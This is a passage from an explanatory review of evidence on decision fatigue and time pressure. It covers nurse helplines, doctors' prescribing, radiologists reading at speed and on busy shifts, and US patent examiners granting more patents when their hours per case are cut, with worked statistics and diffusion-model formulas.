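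| Before and after breaks | Odds of giving the personal default | 2,779 | −9% | −23% to +6% | 26 |
| Before and after breaks | Average urgency, in steps on the scale | 3,794 | −0.06 | −0.15 to +0.03 | 48 |

All the differences are small, and those around breaks are in the opposite direction from what decision fatigue predicts. A rise of 0.07 steps is equivalent to nurses rating seven calls in every hundred one step higher.

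In the same data, the share of calls that nurses gave the highest rating rose from 14.8 per cent at around eight in the morning to 19.3 per cent at around six in the evening and 21.1 per cent at around midnight. This looks very much like decision fatigue, but Andersson and colleagues attribute it to the changing mix of callers, which may depend partly on when local clinics are open. When they compared nurses who were working at the same time, hardly any difference remained.

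### What a Bayes factor above 22 means

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted effect. The odds that there is no effect also depend on what a person believed before seeing the data, so they are not necessarily 22 to 1. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now be about 96 per cent sure that there is no effect. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of the predicted effect should still think it about 29 per cent likely.

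The figure also depends on how large an effect the fatigue hypothesis is assumed to predict. Andersson and colleagues describe their assumption as a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. Researchers often choose a wide curve like this to avoid assuming too much. But the urgency scale spans only four steps, and about 69 per cent of the curve's positive half lies above four. With so much weight on impossible effects, the hypothesis will predict almost any real data badly.

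For the urgency test in the overlapping shifts, we can see how much this matters with an approximate formula for the evidence in favour of fatigue:

B ≈ 1.94 × (s/τ) × e^(z²/2)

Here s is the standard error of the estimate (0.038 steps), z is the estimate divided by its standard error (1.87), and τ is the standard deviation of the effects expected under the hypothesis. The factor of 1.94 comes from counting only effects in the predicted direction. With τ = 10, B is about 0.04, or 1/24, close to the published 1/22.

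The study was designed to detect an effect of d = 0.2, which is about 0.28 steps on this scale. With τ = 0.28, B rises to about 1.5, so the same ratings favour fatigue only slightly. A conventional one-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.03, and a researcher who ran only that test might have reported decision fatigue.

The 95 per cent intervals are a better guide than the Bayes factors because they depend much less on that assumption. The interval for urgency in the overlapping shifts excludes a rise of more than about 0.14 steps, or a d of 0.10. The study is good evidence against a large effect of a long shift, but it does not rule out a small one.

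### How far the two studies disagree

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The strongest Swedish comparison showed no difference between nurses near the end of a shift and nurses near the start, and the Scottish team also found that time since the start of the shift made no difference. Only the Swedish comparison around breaks tests the effect the Scottish team reported.

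If each of the six or seven extra referrals per hundred calls in Scotland had moved a caller up one step on the Swedish scale, the average rating would have risen by about 0.07 steps between one break and the next. The Swedish estimate for calls before a break is a fall of 0.06 steps, and the upper end of its interval is a rise of 0.03, so it excludes a rise of 0.07.

The Swedish comparison may not have covered such a large difference in tiredness, though. A nurse who took exactly five calls between two breaks would have been as fresh for the first of them as for the first call after the second break. If nurses took the calls before a break, on average, only one hour longer after their last rest than the calls after a break, the Scottish rate would predict a rise of about 0.03 steps, which is at the edge of the Swedish interval. Andersson and colleagues also point out that some of the Swedish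 "breaks" may have been paperwork, because they inferred breaks from gaps between calls. The Swedish data therefore count against the Scottish effect but don't clearly rule it out.

The calls also differed in length, averaging 15 minutes in Scotland and 7.6 minutes in Sweden. If the Scottish calls were longer because they were harder, they may have been more tiring, but neither team measured difficulty. Nurses in both countries used software that suggests questions, so having it cannot by itself explain the opposite results.

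Andersson and colleagues criticise earlier research mainly for leaving too much freedom in the analysis. A researcher can choose how long a gap must be to count as a break, which referrals to call cautious, and whether to count calls or hours. Ten unrelated analyses of data that contain no effect have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one result that is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

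That is probably not enough to explain the Scottish result. Allan and colleagues ran four main analyses, used a stricter significance threshold to account for running several, and got p-values of 0.001 or lower for both measures of time since a break. If there were no real effect, ten analyses would produce a p-value that low only about 1 per cent of the time. A hidden difference between callers, such as sicker people getting through at busy times, is a more plausible source of error because collecting more data would not remove it.

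Julia Allan, who led the Scottish study, also reviewed the Swedish one, and Mona Maier joined her in reviewing it at the planning stage. Communications Psychology's *Peer Review File* includes their objections to the first version of the plan. In that version, the Swedish team expected tired nurses to move towards their own usual ratings and also towards both ends of the scale. The team also expected calls to become both shorter and longer, since tiredness could have either effect.

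After the reviewers pointed out that these predictions conflicted, the team rewrote the plan and kept call length only as an exploratory question. Calls were slightly longer before a break than after it, but nurses near the end of a shift had slightly shorter calls than those who had just started. Under the first plan, the team could have presented either result as a sign of decision fatigue.

When the results came in, Allan called the study "elegantly designed" and agreed that the data justified its conclusions. She also argued that time of day is not always misleading. In studies of whether hospital staff wash their hands on entering a ward, for example, the decision is much the same at any hour. The Swedish team accepted that the risk depends on the setting.

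### Whether the advice was right

Neither study measured whether the nurses gave the right advice. In Scotland, the extra referrals before a break may have led to unnecessary appointments, but some may have been for sick people whom a rested nurse would have told to wait. Allan and colleagues had no record of what callers said, so they could not tell whether the extra referrals were needed.

The lack of change in Sweden is just as hard to interpret, because an average can stay the same while mistakes increase. Suppose 20 of 100 callers are seriously ill. A rested nurse sends 18 of them to hospital, along with 2 of the other 80. A tired nurse sends 15 of the seriously ill and 5 of the others. Each nurse sends 20 people, but the rested one makes 4 mistakes and the tired one makes 10.

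To find such mistakes, a helpline would have to follow up its callers, or ask several experienced nurses to listen to recordings without knowing when in the shift each call took place. The second method would also show which calls were ambiguous.

### Doctors and prescriptions

Research on other health workers is also mixed. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. In those 72 studies, 45 per cent of the tests of decision fatigue showed a significant effect.

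If decision fatigue did not exist and researchers published everything, we would expect only about 5 per cent of tests to be significant. But a count like this gives a poorly controlled study the same weight as a good one, and it cannot correct for disappointing results that nobody published. The reviewers also found that studies defined and measured fatigue inconsistently. In surgery, *Does decision fatigue impact on surgical outcomes?* found nine studies and reported that six linked decision fatigue to effects on health professionals, two found no significant influence and one had evidence for both views.

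Emil Persson and Gustav Tinghög, who worked on the Swedish helpline study, had earlier published evidence of decision fatigue among surgeons. They and their colleagues estimated that surgeons at an orthopaedic clinic scheduled an operation for about 40 per cent of the patients they saw first in a half-day shift and about 20 per cent of those they saw last. When they planned the helpline study, they assumed that the published effects, including their own, were too large, and aimed to detect an effect half that size.

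Maier, Powell and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners' Prescribing Decisions*, studied 262,456 consultations with 2,909 Australian family doctors. To make the theory easier to refute, they predicted that doctors would prescribe more antibiotics and fewer statins as the day went on. They reasoned that it is easier to give a patient antibiotics than to explain why they will not help. To prescribe statins, which lower cholesterol, a doctor has to remember to raise the subject, check old test results and persuade a patient who may feel well.

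The researchers therefore expected prescriptions for antibiotics, opioids and benzodiazepines (a group of sedatives) to increase over the day, and those for statins and osteoporosis drugs to fall. Over 15 further patients, about an average day's work, the odds of a prescription rose by 8.7 per cent for antibiotics and fell by 21.9 per cent for statins and 25.0 per cent for osteoporosis drugs. Contrary to the prediction, the odds did not change for opioids and fell by 6.3 per cent for benzodiazepines. An older set of 234,219 consultations gave similar results, except that benzodiazepine prescriptions showed no clear change.

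These effects are small in absolute terms. Doctors prescribed antibiotics in about 12 per cent of consultations, so an 8.7 per cent rise in the odds means about one more prescription per hundred consultations.

Three of the five predictions were right, which supports the theory more than if it could explain any result. But the researchers then suggested that opioid prescribing had not increased because strict Australian rules make opioids an exceptional choice rather than a default. That may be true, but they offered this explanation only after seeing the result. Antibiotic prescribing also rose most steeply between the first five patients and the next five, which is surprisingly soon for tiredness to set in.

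Differences between morning and afternoon patients could produce the same pattern. If people with long-term conditions book their check-ups for the morning and people with sudden infections take whatever slots are left, doctors will prescribe more statins early and more antibiotics late. The main analysis adjusted for patients' age and sex, among other things, but not for the reason for the visit. Booking habits might make the number of patients who need a statin vary over the day, although Allan, a co-author of the prescribing study, argued in her review of the Swedish paper that there is no obvious reason for it to vary.

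The prescribing study also cannot separate tiredness from haste. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that doctors may fall behind schedule as the day goes on. A doctor who is running 40 minutes late has a reason to prescribe antibiotics and postpone discussing cholesterol, even if she isn't tired. If haste is the cause, longer appointments might help more than breaks.

### Loan officers and financial analysts

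Decisions by banks and brokers can later be checked against money gained or lost. Baer and Schnall (2021) studied credit officers at a bank and, according to Maier and colleagues, found that they were less likely to approve loans around midday than early in the day. Refusal is a natural default for a lender, as it was for the parole boards, but a lower approval rate does not by itself show that the officers made worse decisions.

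Financial analysts' forecasts of company earnings offer a better measure, because the companies later publish the real figures and researchers can calculate how wrong each forecast was. According to *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue*, Hirshleifer, Levi and colleagues (2019) studied 605,835 of these forecasts and found that analysts who issued many in a day were less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb. Giving a round number is one such rule.

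This is more useful to an employer than a change in referral or approval rates, because it shows that the work got worse. The cause is less certain. Haste could contribute to the errors, since an analyst with ten forecasts to finish has less time for each than one with two. Analysts may also produce many forecasts on days when a lot of companies release news, and those forecasts may be harder to get right.

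### When the earlier decisions are harder

All these studies count decisions or hours and treat every decision as equally tiring. To learn whether a queue of hard cases tires people faster than a mixed one, researchers would have to vary the difficulty of earlier decisions and see how later ones change.

Levav, Heitmann and colleagues (2010) came close to this in field experiments with people customising products. Car buyers chose features one after another, and some features had many more options than others. The researchers varied the order, so that some buyers chose the features with the most options first and others chose them last. Buyers who began with those features were more likely to accept the default option later on.

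Both groups made the same choices in total, so the number of decisions cannot explain the difference. This comparison is therefore better evidence about difficulty than a curve showing how decisions change over a working day. It also suggests a reviewer might start relying on defaults sooner if the hard cases came first.

But the buyers were choosing for themselves, and most of their choices had no right answer. Someone who takes the standard gear knob after an hour of comparing engines may just have decided that gear knobs do not matter. Buyers could also have learned from the large sets that the default was usually good enough, and then chosen it without being tired. Because everyone faced both large and small sets, the experiment tested the order of hard and easy choices, not the effect of removing the easy ones.

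The ego-depletion experiments also compared harder work with easier work, and the clearest effect came from the antisaccade task, in which people had to look away from a flash, over 30 to 40 minutes. This is a reason to expect that a long run of hard cases could matter. But the task is very different from judging a caller's symptoms, and a nurse may learn from one hard call how to handle the next.

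Some researchers have begun to record what kind of decisions people make at work as well as how many. In *Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue*, a team followed five intensive-care physicians at a German hospital through 38 twelve-hour shifts in late 2025 and graded each clinical decision by severity. After each shift, the physicians decided how to treat patients in a standard set of scenarios. The team calls its analyses exploratory because only five physicians took part, and it had not validated the severity score, which it devised for this study. Severity also differs from difficulty, since a physician may know at once what to do about a cardiac arrest but spend much longer deciding whether a stable patient can leave intensive care.

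A helpline could run a larger test with the records it already keeps. Since calls reach free nurses almost at random, some nurses will by chance get five difficult calls in a row while colleagues on the same shift get a mix. Researchers could compare how the two groups handle the next call. The Swedish service sorts calls into about 200 types, so a panel of nurses could rate in advance how difficult each type usually is. To separate the effects of tiredness from those of haste, the researchers would also need to check that the nurses with the difficult calls were not hurrying to catch up.

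## Deciding against a deadline: moving dots and CT scans

Time pressure is easier to study than fatigue because an experimenter can set a deadline. Psychologists have measured the speed-accuracy trade-off most precisely in tasks that last a second or two, and radiologists have run a similar experiment with CT scans. The laboratory work gives a formula for how much accuracy people lose when they have less time, and the loss depends heavily on how difficult the case is.

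### Watching dots until the direction is clear

In the moving-dots task, a person watches a cloud of dots on a screen and decides whether it is drifting left or right. Only some of the dots move together, and the rest jump to random positions. Experimenters make the task harder by lowering the share of dots that move together, called the motion strength, and when it is zero there is no right answer.

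Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, explain how people judge which way the dots are moving, using a simple version of the diffusion model that Roger Ratcliff published in 1978. In the model, the viewer gets a small, unreliable piece of evidence at each moment. She keeps a running total, counting evidence for "right" as positive and evidence for "left" as negative. The real motion pushes the total steadily one way, while the random dots move it back and forth. After time t, the total has mean μt and variance σ²t, where μ is the strength of the evidence and σ is the amount of noise.

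She answers "right" when the total reaches an upper bound and "left" when it reaches a lower one. If the bounds are far apart, she takes longer but makes fewer mistakes, because a short run of misleading dots is unlikely to move the total to the wrong bound.

Palmer and his co-authors tested six people, including two of themselves. Three numbers per person were enough to describe both speed and accuracy: the height of the bound, the person's sensitivity to motion, and the time taken to see the dots and move the eyes. With the six people's average values, the model gives 72 per cent correct answers in 0.82 seconds when 3.2 per cent of the dots move together, and 98 per cent correct in 0.60 seconds when 12.8 per cent do. Decisions about the weaker motion are therefore slower and less accurate, even though extra time helps whenever there is any motion to see.

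### What half the time costs

The mathematics is simplest when somebody else decides when time is up. Suppose a case has evidence of strength v, the reviewer has time T, and σ is 1. Her total then has an average of vT and a standard deviation of √T. She is right if the total falls on the correct side of zero, which gives

accuracy = Φ(v√T)

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from its average. The evidence grows in proportion to the time but the noise grows only with its square root, because random errors partly cancel out. The table shows what happens when T falls from 1 to 0.5.

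| Evidence strength (v) | Accuracy with full time | Accuracy with half the time | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | almost 100% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 97.7% | 92.1% | 5.6 |
| 1 | 84.1% | 76.0% | 8.1 |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 57.0% | 2.9 |

Halving the time reduces accuracy most on cases of middling difficulty. The largest possible loss is 8.3 percentage points, at a v of about 1.18, where a reviewer with full time would be right 88 per cent of the time. The easiest cases are clear long before the deadline. At a v of 0.25, her accuracy is close to chance with either the full time or half of it, and she would need 16 times the full time to reach 84 per cent. A fully ambiguous case has a v of zero, so no amount of time helps.

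In relative terms, though, mistakes more than triple at a v of 2, from 2.3 to 7.9 per hundred, while at a v of 1 they rise by about half. The middling cases still add more mistakes in absolute terms.

In the imaginary rent office, keeping the target at 40 files leaves the reviewer with only 35 per cent of the time she needs for each hard file. If all the files are equally hard, the formula predicts that her error rate will rise from 10 to 22 per cent, or from four mistakes in 40 files to about nine. This prediction doesn't include any effect of tiredness.

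Palmer and Huk also took part in a second experiment, in which they aimed for an average response time of 0.5, 1 or 2 seconds on the hardest trials. From the results, Palmer and colleagues estimated bounds of about 0.5 under the fastest instruction and 1.3 under the slowest. In the model with their estimates, going from the slowest instruction to the fastest lowers accuracy from 63 to 56 per cent when 0.8 per cent of the dots move together, from 89 to 71 per cent when 3.2 per cent do, and from almost 100 to 97 per cent when 12.8 per cent do. The drop is again largest on trials of middling difficulty.

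### When to give up on a case

Reviewers with a daily target usually have some choice about how to divide their time. Suppose a reviewer has two hours for two cases, a clearer one with a v of 1 and a murkier one with a v of 0.25, with time measured in hours. If she spends an hour on each, she will make 56 mistakes in a hundred such pairs. If she spends ninety minutes on the clearer case and thirty on the murkier one, she will make 54. The gain is small, and she can get it only if she knows which case is clearer.

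A reviewer usually doesn't know how hard a file is when she starts on it. In *The Cost of Accumulating Evidence in Perceptual Decision Making*, Drugowitsch, Moreno-Bote and colleagues (2012) worked out the best rule for when someone in that position should stop and decide. If every case were equally hard, she knew how hard, and each minute carried the same penalty, she should require the same amount of evidence throughout. An inconclusive half hour would then be bad luck, and the next would be as promising as the first. But when difficulty varies, a running total of evidence for and against that is still near zero after a long look suggests that the evidence is weak and that she won't learn much more. She should therefore accept less and less evidence as time passes.

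*Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices* (Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki, 2018) gives another reason to stop deliberating. If someone choosing between two things of unknown value, such as two lunches, still cannot tell which is better after a long time, the two are probably about equally good, and she loses little by choosing the wrong one.

This second reason does not apply to most reviewers. Two flatmates whom the rent office wrongly treats as a couple lose the same amount of money however close the evidence was. The reviewer's reason to stop looking is that she is no longer learning anything, so she should ask the claimants for new information or pass the file to a colleague. The models leave out both options because they allow only two answers.

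Fudenberg and his co-authors also prove that, for someone whose expectations about difficulty are correct, slower decisions are on average no more accurate than faster ones, and usually less accurate. This is because the decisions people choose to make slowly are mostly hard ones, which they make on weaker evidence, even though anyone forced to keep looking would know more.

People can learn to stop deliberating at roughly the right time. In *Incorporation of a Cost of Deliberation Time in Perceptual Decision Making*, Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) gave four people a point for each correct answer about the dots and took one away for each mistake. Partway through, the researchers set deadlines on half of the trials without telling the participants, and cancelled any trial that ran over. On trials without a deadline, response times fell by 34 per cent when there was no motion and by only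 9 per cent when the motion was strongest. Accuracy fell so slightly that the loss was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled all four people's results. Most of the time saved came from trials where watching longer helped little or not at all.

These people had practised for many sessions and learned after every trial whether they were right. They could also see how many points they were earning a minute. A rent reviewer may never find out which of her decisions were wrong, so she has much less chance of learning when to give up.

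### When everything in the queue looks hard

Automatic triage changes the best stopping rule in two opposite ways. First, it gives the reviewer more reason to keep working on a hard file. In the mixed queue, when she spent another twelve minutes on a hard file, she gave up three easy files, nearly all of which she would have got right. Once the easy files have gone, she gives up less than half of another hard file. The model that Drugowitsch and colleagues use counts what a person could gain on the next case against time spent on the current one, so she should be more patient when the next case is also hard.

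Her expectations change too. Fudenberg and colleagues give an approximate formula for the bound after a long time:

bound ≈ 1 / (2c(1/σ₀² + t/α²))

Here c is the penalty for each unit of time, α is the noise in the evidence, and σ₀ measures how far apart the person expects the options to be. A smaller σ₀ lowers the bound, so someone who expects every choice to be close should settle for less evidence, just as most people spend less time choosing lunch than choosing a house.

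A reviewer who comes to regard her whole queue as a matter of opinion may therefore give up early on every file. That saves time on the couple in the flat, but it is a mistake for the claimant with three jobs, whose file contains the right answer. It is also harder for her to spot an unusual file. When most files took four minutes, one that still had no answer after ten stood out, but now every file is like that. It would help if the software showed why it had passed a file on, such as conflicting documents or complicated sums.

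If her target stays at 40 files, she cannot take advantage of time being less valuable, because every extra minute on one file has to come from another that also needs it.

### Radiologists reading at twice their normal speed

Sokolovskaya and colleagues (2015) tested the effects of haste on five radiologists. They timed the radiologists to find their normal pace, then gave each of them 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis to read at that pace and 12 to read twice as fast. The researchers had sorted a pool of 53 scans into four levels of difficulty, and they assigned scans from it at random while keeping the two sets similar in complexity.

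The radiologists had major misses in 6 of 60 scans (10 per cent) at normal speed and 16 of 60 (27 per cent) at double speed. Four of the five did worse at double speed. The difference of 17 points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 30 points, and even that assumes the scans are independent, although each radiologist read 24 of them.

The formula for the dots predicts a smaller rise in the error rate, from 10 to 18 per cent, because halving the time reduces v√T from 1.28 to 0.91. The observed rate was 27 per cent, but its margin of error (about 17 to 39 per cent) just includes 18, so the experiment is too small to show whether the formula works for CT scans.

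This small study separates haste from other causes of error better than any of the larger studies. The same people read similar scans at both speeds, and a dozen scans at a sitting should not exhaust a radiologist. Its weakness is that the change of pace was unrealistic, since few managers would suddenly double the reading speed. In the interview *Increasing Speed Of Radiology Interpretations Increases Interpretation Errors*, Sokolovskaya called for a larger study at several hospitals, with a mix of cases closer to an average workload. According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, the radiologists Muroff and Berlin object to drawing conclusions about all radiologists from studies this small.

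Haste may also change the kind of mistake people make. Edwards and colleagues asked 14 radiologists to report on 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed, and found fewer false alarms under pressure. If hurried readers simply report fewer findings, they will raise fewer false alarms and miss more disease. Nearly all the radiologists managed to report in half their usual time, but they said they could not have kept up that pace.

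### Why ordinary reading times mislead

Outside experiments, the link between speed and error often disappears or reverses. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a study in which CT scans with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes to report, and comparison scans took 25.0. X-rays took 1.2 and 1.0 minutes, respectively. Neither difference was significant, in samples of about 30.

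Vladimir Ivanovic and colleagues compared brain and spine scans that contained a diagnostic error with scans that did not. Errors were more common when the radiologist had taken longer, with an odds ratio of 1.18 (Medical Xpress, 2023). The researchers suggested that complicated scans and interruptions caused the longer times, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Study Assesses Contributing Factors to Diagnostic Errors in Neuroradiology*. The finding therefore doesn't show that radiologists should hurry. Slower decisions about the moving dots were also more often wrong.

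### Busy shifts

Since reading times are hard to interpret, many researchers count the scans a radiologist reads in a shift. The largest of these studies, by Hanna and colleagues (2018), covered 2.9 million examinations at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. Later review found 4,294 major discrepancies, or 0.15 per cent. Radiologists read an average of 119 examinations in shifts with a major discrepancy, compared with 68 in all shifts.

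That looks like strong evidence against heavy workloads, but a shift with 120 scans has twice as many chances of a mistake as one with 60. If every scan carried the same small risk, the average volume of shifts with an error would be

m + s²/m = 67.6 + 60.24²/67.6 ≈ 121

where m is the average volume of all shifts and s is its standard deviation. The observed figure of 119 is almost exactly what we would expect if a busy shift made no difference to the risk per scan.

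Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, avoided this problem by calculating errors per thousand scans. They found that 16 specialists at one American hospital made 643 errors in reading more than 250,000 brain and spine scans between 2014 and 2020. The rate was 1.34 per thousand on shifts of up to 19 scans, 1.88 on shifts of 20 to 28, and 2.60 on busier ones. In a finer breakdown, the rate reached 3.03 on shifts of 67 to 90 scans but fell to 2.07 on busier shifts, of which there were few. The paper describes 3.03 as 226 per cent higher than the lowest rate, but it is 2.26 times as high, or 126 per cent higher.

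These rates are better evidence that busy shifts carry more risk, but they don't show whether haste or tiredness is responsible. A radiologist who reads 70 scans in nine hours has less than eight minutes for each and has made 70 sets of decisions by the end. Ivanovic and colleagues also did not adjust for the length of the shifts, which ranged from six to twelve hours, so thirty scans could mean five an hour on a short evening shift or two and a half an hour on a long weekend one.

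They did not adjust for the difficulty of the scans either. They suspect that busy shifts include more easy scans, such as normal head scans, which would make the true effect of volume larger than it looks. They recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans a shift, but nothing in the data suggests that risk jumps at the 27th. They chose the cutoffs that separated the error rates most clearly, which tends to exaggerate the differences.

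A limit on the number of scans would also need to change with the case mix. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists allowed for this in its 2012 guidance, which Ivanovic and colleagues cite. The guidance recommended no more than six CT or MRI examinations an hour, of which no more than two should be complex. Under such a rule, a radiologist with only complex scans in the queue would have a limit of two an hour instead of six.

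### Long shifts and nights

Hanna and colleagues' study is more informative about shift length. Errors came 9.0 hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. If errors occurred evenly through a shift, the shift would have to last about 18 hours for the average to be 9.0. This timing is better evidence of tiredness than the volume figures are of haste, although the number of errors in each hour also depends on how many scans radiologists read in that hour, and what kind.

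In an experiment with 12 radiologists, Tarek Hanna's team found that they took 45 per cent longer over each case when tired after overnight work, according to AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* (2018). Their diagnostic performance also got worse, and hurrying cannot explain that decline because they were taking longer.

Readers can instead speed up over a single session. Sian Taylor-Phillips and Markus Elze reanalysed six published studies and found that the time per case fell by 9 to 23 per cent in four of them, AuntMinnieEurope reports. A drop in accuracy late in such a session could come from haste, tiredness or both. Readers may also speed up because they are getting used to the task.

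Night work offers a partial way to separate the causes, because nights can be tiring without being rushed. AuntMinnie's *CT interpretation errors more common after hours* describes a study by Patel and colleagues of 10,090 body CT scans that 32 radiologists in specialist training read outside normal hours. They made more errors at night, particularly late in the shift. But in a 2025 study of junior radiologists in emergency work, *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, seniors corrected reports slightly less often at night than by day, though the difference was not significant. The night staff completed about 20 reports an hour, compared with 26 by day, and had at least 24 hours' rest before a night shift. More time per report may have made up for the tiredness, or the rest may have prevented it, but the data don't show which.

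The type of scan also seems to matter. A 2025 review, *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging*, cites major discrepancy rates of 0.13 per cent by day and 0.14 per cent overnight for X-rays, ultrasound and ordinary CT. For MRI and CT scans of blood vessels, the rates were 0.15 per cent by day and 0.23 per cent overnight. If those scans are harder to read, as seems likely, working at night increased discrepancies more on the harder scans. But patients who need an urgent MRI at three in the morning probably differ from those with one booked for the afternoon, which could explain some of the increase.

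Error rates can depend more on differences between patients than on the workload. *Emergency Department Boarding, Crowding, and Error*, a study of one hospital's emergency patients, found that the most urgent cases had 2.9 times the usual error rate. Errors did not increase when the department had more patients, and if anything fell slightly. Urgency is only a rough guide to difficulty, since staff do more for very sick patients and so have more chances to make a mistake.

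### Where scans and files differ from dots

The formula assumes that a person takes in evidence steadily from everything in front of her, but a radiologist has to search for it. If she hurries past a fifth of the images in a scan, she will miss any tumour in them, however obvious. Haste can therefore cause mistakes even on findings that are easy to recognise, which we would not expect from the moving dots.

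*Risk Factors for Perceptual-versus-Interpretative Errors in Diagnostic Neuroradiology* distinguishes findings that radiologists overlooked from those they saw but misjudged. Earlier studies cited in the paper put overlooked findings at 60 to 80 per cent of radiologists' errors. In the paper's own data, radiologists who overlooked something had been reading 6.0 cases an hour, compared with 5.0 for those who misjudged a finding. The overlooked findings also came later in the shift, on the 24th case on average instead of the 18th. Because every scan contained an error, the comparison cannot show how much haste raises the overall risk of error, but it does suggest that hurried or tired radiologists are more likely to miss things than to misinterpret them.

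Extra time also improves accuracy less with a case file than the formula implies. The dots provide new evidence for as long as the person watches, but a file contains a fixed set of documents. Once the reviewer has read and understood them all, rereading them adds little, so her accuracy will level off, perhaps well below 100 per cent.

Some work does not improve gradually. If the reviewer runs out of time before reaching the third wage of the claimant with three jobs, most of the earlier work on the file is wasted.

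## Patent examiners: what happens when the hours per case are cut

Reading a dozen CT scans at double speed can show the effects of haste in one sitting, but most throughput targets stay in place for years, which gives people time to adapt. Promotions at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) allow a longer test, because a promoted examiner usually gets fewer hours for each application while the applications still come from the same pool.

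For a limited time, a patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention. The invention must be new and not obvious to someone skilled in the field. An examiner reads the application, searches earlier patents and publications (the prior art), and sends the applicant a first decision. Examiners grant about one application in ten at this stage. Usually they reject at least some of the claims, the sentences that define what the patent would cover, and the applicant rewrites them or argues back before the examiner decides again.

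### Counts, base hours and grades

The office measures output in credits called counts, and a finished application is normally worth two. According to *Empirical Essays in Innovation Economics* (Wilson-deGrazia, 2019), an examiner earns 1.25 counts for a first rejection and the remaining 0.75 when she later grants or finally rejects the application, or the applicant abandons it. If she grants it straight away, she earns both counts at once.

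The hours allotted per case depend on the technology and the examiner's grade. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), a set of slides on the current rules, lists base hours from about 19 in the quickest fields to about 35 in the slowest. These apply to an examiner at GS-12, a grade towards the upper end of the federal pay scale. For other grades, the office divides the base hours by a position factor, which is 0.7 at GS-7 and 1.35 at GS-14.

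In a field with 19 base hours, an examiner at GS-7 has 27.1 hours for each application (19/0.7), and one at GS-14 has 14.1 (19/1.35). In the 2025 fiscal year, examiners spent about 77 per cent of their 80-hour fortnight, or 61.6 hours, on examination. At that rate, the GS-7 examiner should finish about 2.3 applications a fortnight and the GS-14 examiner about 4.4. If the GS-14 examiner finishes 4.6, she earns 64.7 hours of credit for 61.6 hours of work, and her score is 105 per cent.

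Frakes and Wasserman (2017) report in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* that most of these allotments had hardly changed since 1976, apart from two extra hours per application in 2010. In a review the office commissioned that year, a junior examiner said of the workload, "I'm essentially fighting for my life." Examiners may average their hours over all their applications, much as the reviewers in the rent office do, but the office strongly encourages them to meet their quota every two weeks.

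### Following examiners through their promotions

Promotion from GS-7 to GS-14 roughly halves the hours an examiner gets per application. The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who cannot find and explain a reason to reject it in the time available has to grant it. Frakes and Wasserman therefore predicted that examiners would grant more patents as their hours per application shrank. The default here is to grant, whereas for the parole boards it was to refuse.

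The researchers collected 1.4 million applications that the office had settled by July 2012 and compared the decisions that each of about 9,000 examiners made at different grades. Comparing each examiner only with themselves matters because lenient examiners might be more likely to win promotion. Supervisors assign applications within a technical team more or less at random, so a promoted examiner should not receive easier ones. Some examiners wait longer than others for promotion, which helped the researchers separate the effect of a new grade from that of another year's experience.

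The table shows the hours allotted in artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields. It also shows how much the share of applications that examiners granted across all fields changed compared with GS-7.

| Grade | Hours per application (AI) | Rise in grant rate, in points | Rise with years of experience held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
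| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, signs first decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The office granted 68 per cent of applications overall, so even a rise of 10 points is large. This lower estimate is safer than the higher ones because it holds experience constant, and examiners tend to grant more after their first two years whatever their grade. Frakes and Wasserman calculate that the office would issue 40,000 to 45,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as many hours per case as a GS-7 examiner, but they use the higher estimates. With experience held constant, the number would be about half as large.

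Tiredness is an unlikely cause. A senior examiner works the same hours as a junior one and finishes four or five applications a fortnight, which is far fewer decisions than a helpline nurse makes in one shift.

The reasons for rejection changed as well. To reject an invention as already known, an examiner needs one earlier document that contains all of it. To reject it as obvious, she usually has to find several documents that each contain part of it and explain why a skilled person would have combined them. Obviousness accounted for 45 per cent of the grounds for rejection on average, but with experience held constant, its share was 4.6 percentage points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7. In many obviousness cases, the documents exist but take effort to find, so an examiner with more hours is more likely to find them.

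The evidence on searching is weaker. Frakes and Wasserman measured how much of the prior art listed in each granted patent came from the examiner rather than the applicant. The examiner's share was 5 percentage points lower at GS-14, but only 2 points lower once they controlled for experience. The measure also excludes applications that the office rejected.

### Whether the extra patents were weak

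Granting more patents would not be a problem if examiners with plenty of time had been too strict. The parole studies had no good way to settle that kind of question. For patents, U.S. decisions can be compared with those of the European Patent Office and the Japan Patent Office, because many inventors apply to all three. The European and Japanese offices have similar standards and spend more on each application.

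Frakes and Wasserman found 172,103 American patents whose owners had also applied to two foreign patent offices. Of these, 44 per cent were allowed by both offices. The share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by examiners at pay grade GS-14 than for those granted by examiners at GS-7, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 3 to 11 points.

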